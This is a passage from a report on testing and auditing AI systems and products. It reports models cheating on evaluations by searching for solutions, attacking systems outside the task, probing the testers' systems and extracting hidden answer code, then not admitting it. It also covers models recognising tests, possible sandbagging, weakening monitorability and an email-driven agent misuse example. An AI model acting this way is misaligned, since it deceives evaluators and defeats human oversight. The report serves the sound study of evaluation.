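One remedy is to remove the clues that a model is being tested. The AI Security Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for its alignment tests. To check whether such efforts succeed, developers can compare how often a model mentions a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates except in tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards, where the model sometimes correctly remarked on what the user was trying to do. The report adds that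 a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from real conversations. They took conversations users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, forecast how common each would be after release, and checked the forecasts against real use. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, the new model mentioned tests about as often as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

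The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Most estimated rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would cheat in one particular way in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Across all 20 categories, the method was no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

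Outside laboratories rarely have access to users' conversations with a developer's models, though Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of conversations. Forecasting from recorded conversations also works better for common faults in ordinary chat than for rare disasters. A laboratory that wants to know what happens when a skilled criminal uses a model still has to construct that situation itself.

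The other remedy is to study the model's internal activity, which is one reason Apollo Research, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), asks for more than the ability to send questions. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect the pattern of activity that occurs when a model recognises a test. They can also weaken that pattern and run the test again. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which weakening the pattern made a model behave more as it does in real use. But it also cites a warning that a probe may respond to the format of a prompt rather than to awareness, so a laboratory needs several kinds of measurement to compare with one another.

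### Deliberate underperformance

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can be misleading. The model may have underperformed deliberately, which testers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it has learned, from its training or from the test itself, that a high score leads to restrictions. A developer could also train it to do badly on a particular test. Testers can't tell from the score alone whether the model sandbagged, lacks the skill, or has a skill that they did too little to draw out.

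Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. However, it lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) more common, than Anthropic believes. The two limitations are linked because a model has to recognise a test of its abilities before it can selectively hold back on it.

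Further training can help testers distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one. If a model improves sharply after training on a few worked examples, it probably had most of the skill already, because a missing skill should take much longer to teach. Testers can also look for scores that are inconsistent with the model's results on related tasks. Neither check is conclusive, and Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also use access to model internals to look for sandbagging.

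### Cheating and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that finds the answer key can pass a test without showing the skill being tested. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. One model was given a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible, and it tried so persistently to reach the institute's own testing systems that it set off a security alert.

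More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests to the institute that training methods matter a good deal. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not always admit to an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute therefore uses a second model to search the records for cheating, and its staff read the records behind every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated those results, but it expects these methods to become less effective as models improve.

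If cheating is common enough, a laboratory may be unable to give a result at all. This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access: the final model, a version without its guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

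METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks needed to locate the model's limit, so the range extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

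METR still reached a conclusion, but had to base it on further test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals at software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. The inference is reasonable, but would be least reliable for a model that broke sharply with the trend, which is the kind of model such tests are most needed to detect.

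The model's open misbehavior partly reassured METR. OpenAI had detected and disclosed incidents during its own use of the model, which suggests it would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. A model that had really improved would also show fewer faults. METR concludes that evaluators cannot distinguish the two with a conventional test before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

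### Leaked questions and short deadlines

A model can also be trained on the answers to a test. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions, solutions and discussions of both. Researchers call this data contamination. It can happen without any misconduct by the developer, and even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

Suppose a model can solve half of the problems of a certain kind, and 30 of the 100 questions in a test were in its training data. If it remembers all 30 answers and solves half of the other 70 questions, it scores 65%, but it would still solve only half of new problems. Running the test again would give much the same score, so the usual range for chance variation would not reveal the 15-point inflation.

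The main remedy is to keep questions private and replace them regularly. Testers can also change the names and numbers in an old question, or compare scores on questions written before and after the developer collected its training data. A sharp fall in scores on the new questions suggests the model had memorised the old ones, provided the two sets are equally difficult. A developer that runs a test on its own computers may still be able to see private questions. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, partly to stop it from "teaching to the test".

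Short deadlines can distort results because thorough testing takes weeks. A laboratory with ten days will probably run the automated tests but spend less time improving prompts, training the model further and reading the test records. Less work on prompts and training may make the model look weaker than it is, while cheating missed in the records may make it look stronger. The AI Security Institute warns that faster releases could make it difficult for outside testers to do the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

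Developers can save testers some of this time. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When testers still run out of time, the laboratory should report how long it had and what it tried, and should present the score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. After release, thousands of users keep looking for better prompts and tools, so a model's practical abilities can grow even if the model doesn't change.

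### What the test left out

A result that is correct for the system in the laboratory can also be wrong for the company's products. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it represented the whole.

First, the laboratory may test only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also run research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result for the public chatbot is accurate for that product, but it reveals little about an internal agent that can change the company's own code. The laboratory needs a list of the developer's systems before it can choose which to test, and at present it usually depends on the developer for that list.

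Settings can also change after the test. The developer may leave the model's files unchanged but give it a new tool, relax a filter, change its standing instructions or send some users' questions to a different model. Suppose the hospital agent could read the security settings but not edit them when the laboratory tested it, and an update a month later lets it edit them. The 300 clean trials then no longer support any claim about whether the agent will switch off the logs.

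Finally, components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. An assistant that only summarises incoming email cannot damage a hospital's network. An agent that resets passwords may be safe as long as it takes instructions only from staff. If the hospital connects the two, a stranger's email might cause the agent to reset a doctor's password, even though each component passed its own test. Testing a model alone can also overstate the system's risk, because strong controls may keep that risk low even if the model has worrying abilities.

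Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. A significant change in these conditions would suspend the finding until someone had reviewed it. Automated checks would monitor the settings that change fastest, while auditors would reassess matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Brundage and colleagues found no agreement on what should trigger a new review, and developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers update most regulated products.

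Monitoring after release avoids many of these problems because it observes the system with its actual settings and users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose faults together. For AI agents, the monitor is often a second model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it does harm.

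But monitors may detect some harms only after they have happened, and a developer cannot monitor a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

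## Testing AI products in the setting where they are used

Some of these problems are smaller when a laboratory tests a finished product in one setting. Anyone can ask a general model anything, but a tool that summarises bowel examination reports at one hospital has one job, a known group of patients and a small number of trained users. The laboratory can take its test cases from the hospital's own records and write down the correct answers in advance.

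A product also has more parts that can fail than a model does. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the British public sector, separates evaluating the model from testing the whole system, which includes data flow, links to other software and the screens staff use. Departments that follow it repeat their tests whenever the model, its data or the surrounding software changes. They also test more when mistakes could do more harm, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs far less testing than one that diagnoses illness.

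Many products leave the final decision to a member of staff, so the outcome depends partly on whether that person notices the product's mistakes. A test of the software alone cannot measure this. For example, a doctor who compares every summary with the original report will catch errors that a more trusting colleague misses.

Some products, such as medical devices, already have a safety regulator, but the regulator may still be learning how to handle AI. *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a pilot that Britain's medicines regulator ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Manufacturers worked with a network of experts to design and carry out a test plan for each AI medical device. The regulator wanted to find out where its guidance and rules needed to change.

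### One product test, step by step

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built a tool that reads the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue analysis. It summarises them and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital hoped to use the tool widely without having a person check every summary. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested it. (The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.)

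The hospital first specified two risks. The tool might extract a fact incorrectly, or its recommendation might depart from the American clinical guidelines the hospital had chosen. SoftServe created checks for both. The tool had to find eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a conventional computer program, so that the same facts would always lead to the same recommendation.

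SoftServe tested the tool on about 100 of the hospital's own past reports, with patients' identities removed. Hospital staff and medical specialists recorded the correct answers for each report, and SoftServe compared the tool's facts and recommendations with those answers. It also looked for contradictions, such as a summary that reported no adenomas (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) but gave a size for the largest one.

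The scores are confidential, but the foundation published some of the lessons. The tool sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several findings each justify the same recommendation, so an error in one doesn't change it. A test of only the final recommendations would have missed these errors, even though the same error could change the advice for another patient. SoftServe's own program was imperfect too, because it lacked rules for a few unusual cases.

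The work took about 30 hours of staff time, far less than the weeks needed to test a leading general model thoroughly. But 100 reports is a small sample. Even if the tool had made no mistakes, the calculation used earlier for the hospital agent would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its error rate. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 such reports a year would get 150 wrong summaries. A perfect score on 1,000 reports, a number the foundation mentions for future work, would lower the bound to 0.3%, or 15 wrong summaries a year.

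Small samples are an even bigger problem when a laboratory wants to know whether a product works equally well for different patients. If only ten of the 100 reports came from patients under 40, the product could get all ten right and still have an error rate as high as 26% for that age group. The published account of the Changi test gives no results by patient group.

This analysis is easier for radiology products because image files usually include information about the patient and the scanner. *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab* describes software that lets a hospital compare products on its own images before it buys one. The software breaks down the results by patient demographics and scanner, since a product may do worse on images from an unfamiliar machine. It tests robustness by adding noise, changing the contrast and inserting typical image faults. It produces a report in the same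 format for every product. The description comes from the software's seller and includes no results from a hospital. The method also requires suppliers to run their products on the hospital's images before a sale, which Aival has found they will do if the customer asks.

### Robots and other machines

A robot needs a different kind of test because its surroundings change as it moves. LNE, the French national laboratory, has three platforms for testing robots, and each makes up for a weakness in the others.

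The first is pure simulation. LNE can run a robot's software through several million variations of an environment and repeat any of them exactly. But the simulation tests only the algorithm, not the robot's control loop or the time the robot takes to process data, so a robot that makes the right decision too slowly could pass.

On the second platform, the real robot moves inside a large curved screen that shows a simulated scene. Cameras track the robot, and the scene changes to match its movements. This lets LNE see how the machine performs with its actual computing power and battery. The third platform is physical, with rough ground, mazes, handles and valves for the robot to operate, and a chamber for testing it at different temperatures. These trials are the most realistic, but a laboratory can run far fewer of them.

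LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* explains that a few physical trials are not enough because the behaviour of an AI system can be "non-convex", so success under two conditions does not guarantee success under the conditions between them. A delivery robot that works at noon and at midnight might still fail at dusk. Simulation can cover the hours between if it is accurate enough. In Prissma, a French project to design an approval process for self-driving vehicles, LNE led the work on how much of the evidence could come from simulation and how to certify the quality of simulated tests.

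After a test, the client receives a report it can use in its own risk analysis and when seeking approval under EU law. LNE's description of its services lists the kinds of product it has tested but gives no individual results, so outsiders can judge the design of its tests but not how often products do badly in them.

As with audits, a finding about a product holds only under stated conditions. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say these conditions should include the permitted uses, the users, who has the authority to decide, and what the tester left out. They also say a finding should not automatically carry over to another workplace or group of people. By that rule, a second hospital could reuse SoftServe's method but would need to test the tool on its own reports.

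### Subsidised testing in the European Union

The European Union subsidises product tests through its testing and experimentation facilities. *Evaluation of AI algorithms in health* (Cabon, 2025) lists four: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and Citcom.AI for cities. The facilities give companies access to existing laboratories. For example, agrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)* offers LNE's platforms to companies that make AI for agriculture. LNE also coordinates the French partners in three of the European projects.

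Small companies and start-ups based in Europe may qualify for a discount on LNE's prices. The French state also gave LNE €390,000 to create the room with the curved screen, almost half of the investment required for all three platforms. Subsidies probably lead more small companies to test their products, but nobody can tell from the number of tests whether the products become safer, because that depends on what the companies do with the reports.

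### NIST's ARIA pilot

In the United States, NIST piloted a method for testing whole applications with human users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST chose three harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones. Describing television series without revealing the plot represented protecting private or dangerous information. Meal planning represented the risks of personalised advice, and travel planning represented the risk that a model confidently gives false information.

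NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent them a fixed script, which included a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the meal planner to include an ingredient the user was allergic to. In field testing, people used the applications for their own plans and then filled in a questionnaire. Experts also read the conversations and marked faults.

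Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined the results, which include the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, then averaged the answers within each kind of test. An application's overall score is the worst of its three results. NIST (2025) published these examples:

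| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The kind of test that produced the worst result differed between applications. If NIST had used only the script, the television application would have looked fairly safe, and the meal planner would have looked much worse than it seemed to its users.

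Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that the experts saw, the application may handle isolated scripted requests badly, or the script may not resemble real use. The first reason can explain only part of the gap, because experts also scored the field testers' conversations at 3.56, much closer to the users' 2.03 than to the 6.30 from the script. Chance may also have contributed, since the high scripted scores came from small samples. The overall score is the worst result, so a few bad answers to the script were enough to determine it.

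The scores cannot be used to rank the applications, because each one performed a different task and NIST had not yet calculated how uncertain the scores were. Some questions also need improvement. In field testing, the score for superfluous information was 7.41 for one application and 7.42 for the other two. Greenberg and colleagues treat superfluous information as a recurring fault, but scores this similar may mean that the question could not distinguish between the applications. In 111 of 964 initial judgements, the experts could not decide whether an application had broken its rules, even though the tasks were simple.

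The pilot was a trial of the method, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* stresses that ARIA does not certify products. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. Field testing makes it hard for developers to train a model on the test in advance because, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check*, nobody can easily predict what thousands of different people will type.

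### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore started with products that companies were already using or about to launch. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation brought together 17 organisations with AI applications and 16 testing companies. The Changi hospital test was part of this pilot. Every tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model.

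The organisations chose which risks to test, and worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Their measures were often very specific. One measure for Changi Airport's chatbot was the share of refused questions that it should have answered. A test of harmful content would miss these mistaken refusals. The supplier of a hiring tool compared results by sex, by race and by the two combined. To test an anti-money-laundering assistant, the testing company Resaro corrupted 100 ordinary queries, for example by deleting values or inserting wrong numbers.

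Testers rarely found a ready-made set of questions that suited the application, except when they checked for harmful content. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a public health chatbot, reaches the same conclusion about fixed test sets. Most testers had to write new cases, collect past data or generate realistic examples with another model. They also relied heavily on models to mark the answers, and many warned that people had to check the marking.

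The organisers did not ask to see the test results. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot produced advice on how to test and no public evidence of how well the 17 applications worked.

The pilot has since become a permanent programme. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, when Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testers. One of the newer cases is a voice assistant that helps medical students practise talking to patients. *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that fixing one fault sometimes caused another elsewhere. So after each repair, a tester has to repeat the earlier tests as well as the one the product failed.

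### The plan for health AI assurance laboratories

In a January 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of private laboratories to test medical AI in the United States. The laboratories would test a product before a hospital adopted it, while the hospital was introducing it and during later use. CHAI would certify each laboratory after checking its expertise, the quality of its patient data and its ability to protect suppliers' trade secrets. A small hospital without its own data scientists could then rely on the results.

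The laboratories would operate outside any government regulatory process. In an interview covered by Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*, Troy Tazbaz, who led digital health at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said the agency had no authority to regulate them. Developers would use the laboratories to check their models before applying for FDA approval. The FDA could still reject a product that a laboratory had wrongly passed, but it could not discipline the laboratory. Many hospital tools never need FDA approval, so a laboratory's opinion might be the only outside check on them.

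The plan also drew objections about conflicts of interest. CHAI's members include technology companies that sell AI to hospitals, and the coalition would help write the standards and decide who was fit to apply them. Testing also requires good patient data, and the organisations with the most data are large hospital systems. Some of these develop AI themselves, so they could end up testing a competitor's product.

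CHAI describes the laboratories as "being set up" and does not name any that it has certified. For now, the proposal is better evidence that there is demand for shared testing than that these laboratories can meet it. A small hospital still has to test products itself, pay someone else to test them or trust the supplier.

### Catastrophic risks or everyday uses

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the United States is building independent testing for the wrong audience, or at least one that is too small. They examine laws and bills on independent verification organisations, bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. Most rules requiring these checks apply to the developers of the most capable models and concern catastrophic harm. For example, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on imminent risks that could kill at least 50 people or cause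 a billion dollars of damage.

A hospital's mistakes with a summarising tool would probably never reach that threshold. Yet far more organisations use AI than develop it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need to know how a product will affect their work, staff and customers. The paper's main argument is that policymakers have confused the question of whom to evaluate with that of whose decisions the evidence should support.

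Missing information makes the problem worse. A tester needs information from both the developers, who know how they built a model, and the organisations that use it, which know what happens in practice if anyone records it. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for the data, the agency could not supply them completely or on time, which weakened the audits.

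The paper's four authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and three of them helped write the plan for the ARIA pilot, so they would probably benefit from more demand for this kind of testing. Their description of the laws is nonetheless largely accurate, and the Michigan case shows that the gap can obstruct even a public auditor.

Defenders of the current emphasis can reply that scarce experts should work on the gravest risks first. Kalkar and colleagues accept that few people are qualified to evaluate AI. Unlike a faulty hospital tool, an engineered virus cannot be withdrawn after its release. Regulators, contracts and courts also give users of ordinary products some protection. A survey cited in the paper gives this reply some support, since respondents considered independent verification most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was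 too weak.

But harm can be severe without being catastrophic. A missed cancer or a wrongly refused benefit can be impossible to put right for the person affected. The two kinds of testing also don't always compete for the same people. Marking Changi's colonoscopy reports, for example, needed different specialists from those who could assess a model's ability to attack computer networks. They compete more seriously for public money, legislators' attention and the small number of people who know how to design a sound test.

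The reply therefore justifies assigning the rarest specialists to catastrophic risks first, but not leaving ordinary users without the information they need to run their own tests. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share that information, under security rules, with anyone officially designated to evaluate a product in use. This would take little of the specialists' time, and the Changi test suggests that a hospital with good records and the right information could learn a good deal in about 30 hours.

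## How AI laboratories differ from ordinary testing laboratories

A small hospital that can't test an AI product itself has to decide whose results to trust. For most other equipment, it could look for an accredited laboratory, meaning that an authorised body has checked the laboratory's competence in specific tests. Accreditation bodies normally check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. According to *ISO/IEC 17025*, a summary by the American accreditation body ANAB, the standard requires laboratories to be competent and impartial and to operate consistently. It applies to laboratories of any size and makes it easier for countries to accept each other's results.

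Accreditation covers specific tests. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) is a certificate for a laboratory near Barcelona that tests car electronics and other components. It lists a published method for each test and expires in June 2028. One test, bulk current injection, checks whether radio interference can make a component malfunction.

To test the unit that controls a car's electric windows, a laboratory clamps a probe around the unit's wires and induces a radio-frequency current, much as a nearby transmitter would. An engineer changes the frequency in steps and watches whether the windows move by themselves. The test method specifies details such as the position of the probe.

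The laboratory's instruments must also be traceable. An unbroken chain of comparisons with increasingly accurate meters must link the meter that measures the current to a national standard. Each comparison has a known uncertainty, which the laboratory includes in the stated uncertainty of its own result. *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from another accreditor, IAS, adds that the assessment covers staff, methods, equipment and the validity of results. The laboratory also has to deal with threats to its impartiality, such as a bonus for staff whose clients pass.

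Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser gives several of them the same item and compares their results. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* lists a separate standard for proficiency testing, ISO/IEC 17043.

An accredited result does not prove that the car is safe. It gives the buyer good reason to think that another competent laboratory would have got much the same result. AI laboratories can seldom offer that yet:

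| Requirement | Nearest AI counterpart | Does it exist? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named scope | A named test, model version and settings | For simple tests | Vague claims about danger |
| Validated method | Question sets, agent tasks, human trials | Partly | Methods age within months |
| Traceable calibration | Shared questions and reference models | Barely | Ability has no agreed unit |
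| Stated uncertainty | A range for chance variation | Partly | Errors from the set-up |
| Impartiality | The same rules | Could apply now | Dependence on developers |
| Competent staff | The same checks | Could apply now | No agreed qualification |
| Proficiency testing | Joint exercises by government institutes | In early form | No agreed correct result |
| Control of the item | An isolated computer environment | Yes, but it varies | No common requirements |

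### Methods that age and scores without a unit

An AI laboratory could write a narrow scope today, such as measuring how many questions in a fixed set a named version of a model answers correctly. A broader entry, such as measuring a model's ability to help novices make a pathogen, would require a method that the laboratory had validated, or shown to be fit for that purpose. ISO/IEC 17025 accepts a laboratory's own methods if they are validated, so a published standard is not strictly necessary. But no laboratory can compare a pathogen test with real attacks, the way engineers can compare the window test with what happens to real cars near transmitters.

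Validation also takes time, and a method for testing AI may be obsolete before anyone finishes validating it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years. Tasks that challenged the best models when a committee began its work would be far too easy by the time it published the method.

Traceability is even harder to achieve, because AI testing has no standard unit like the ampere. A score of 70% on one set of questions cannot be converted into a score on another. Shared questions would help a little. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models in selected areas on data that only it holds, so every model would face the same questions.

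A laboratory could also keep a reference model, a downloadable model whose files never change, and test it regularly, as a chemist checks a balance with a known weight. If the model's score changed by more than chance would explain, something in the laboratory's set-up must have changed. These checks would show whether the laboratory was consistent, but not whether its scores indicate how dangerous a model is.

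AI testing laboratories don't need new science to be impartial and competent. A laboratory can already disclose who pays it, stop staff from testing companies in which they own shares, and have an experienced colleague watch new testers at work. The obstacles are practical. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few developers, and that the bodies that would set standards and accredit evaluators are still at an early stage.

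### An item that changes and reacts

A laboratory that tests a window air conditioner has the unit itself, identified by a serial number, and can test it again if someone disputes the result. The most capable AI models usually stay on the developer's computers, and an AI laboratory sends its questions over the internet. It has to trust the developer that the model doesn't change during testing and that it is the version customers will use. A year later, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

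Models that anyone can download avoid most of this difficulty. But two laboratories can still run the same model differently, for example if one compresses its files to fit on cheaper hardware.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Ordinary laboratories have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. The cars had passed in properly run laboratories, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so asking the developer may not reveal whether it does.

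### The joint testing exercises

AI's closest equivalent to proficiency testing is a series of exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have published three exercises so far.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public tests because they were more interested in comparing their methods than in learning about the model.

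Three institutes tested the model on school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Singapore got a score of 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and records and found two causes. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, so most of the original gap came from how the institutes ran the test, not from the model's mathematical ability.

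For a test of reading comprehension, which included some questions that the text could not answer, the institutes deliberately prepared the model in different ways:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singaporean | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| American | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

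Organisers of proficiency tests often compare two results by dividing the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% uncertainties. If E is above 1, the results differ by more than the stated uncertainties can explain. For the British and American reading scores, E is 9.4 / 0.5, or 18.8, if the published uncertainties are 95% uncertainties. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide, E is still 9.4. For the corrected British and American mathematics scores, 94.8 ± 0.6 and 96.4 ± 0.5, E is about 2 under the first assumption and about 1 under the second.

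The uncertainties stated for the reading test left out nearly everything that made the three institutes disagree, though none of them necessarily made a mistake. The British score shows how the model performs with simple instructions, while the American score is closer to the best the model can do. An ordinary test method would have specified the instructions, so two laboratories could not have measured different things under the same name.

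Giving every model the same prompts is not always right, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that laboratories always score answers in the same way, but decide whether to use identical prompts according to the purpose of the test. A laboratory looking for a model's full ability may adapt the prompts, provided it records each change and its effect. This advice is sensible, but it allows one laboratory to put more effort into testing than another. A stricter method might fix the hours and computing power that testers use on each model.

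Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In some categories, models passed about 99% of the time.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third and most ambitious joint testing exercise, which was about AI agents and had two parts. The Network first published the results in July 2025.

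The first part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes marked the records for the languages their staff knew, so this part compared ways of marking more than it compared laboratories. A larger closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller downloadable one about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so these figures are not rates of good and bad conduct.

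Two other models also marked the records. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and the marking models treated the request as harmless. If a laboratory had relied on these models alone, marking could easily have introduced more error than chance did.

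The human markers had difficulties too. They disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. When a record was unclear, some markers still chose pass or fail, while others marked it as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend that laboratories agree on ambiguous tasks before they start.

The second part tested cyber skills and came closer to a comparison of laboratories. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models on 40 professional-level hacking tasks and 79 easier ones. They started with the same set-up, including ten attempts at each task and a limit on how much text a model could process. Then each laboratory changed one setting at a time.

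Most of the changes made little difference. Changing the prompts or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. One model did worse when its answers were allowed to vary more, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the first model's text allowance brought almost no extra successes, even though it had used up the original allowance in about 81% of its failures on the hard tasks. It had mostly used the text on approaches that failed.

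The choice of tasks mattered most, but the number of attempts at each task also mattered. On the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, so the results of a single attempt at each would have depended partly on luck. Estimates grew steadier over the first five attempts and hardly improved after that.

Changing the prompts greatly affected the score in the first exercise but had no significant effect in the third. The two findings are compatible because the models, tasks and prompts were all different. A laboratory therefore cannot know in advance which settings it has to control. For each new kind of test, it has to vary the settings and measure the effect, as the three laboratories did.

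These exercises fall short of true proficiency testing, in which an organiser knows or works out the right result and tells each laboratory how far it was from that value. The AI institutes instead planned the tests together and helped one another find mistakes, which is a better way to improve methods but doesn't show an outsider which laboratory to trust. Since the third exercise, the Network has concentrated on written guidance. After the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that members would next agree further best practices, particularly for agents.

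### Containing the item during the test

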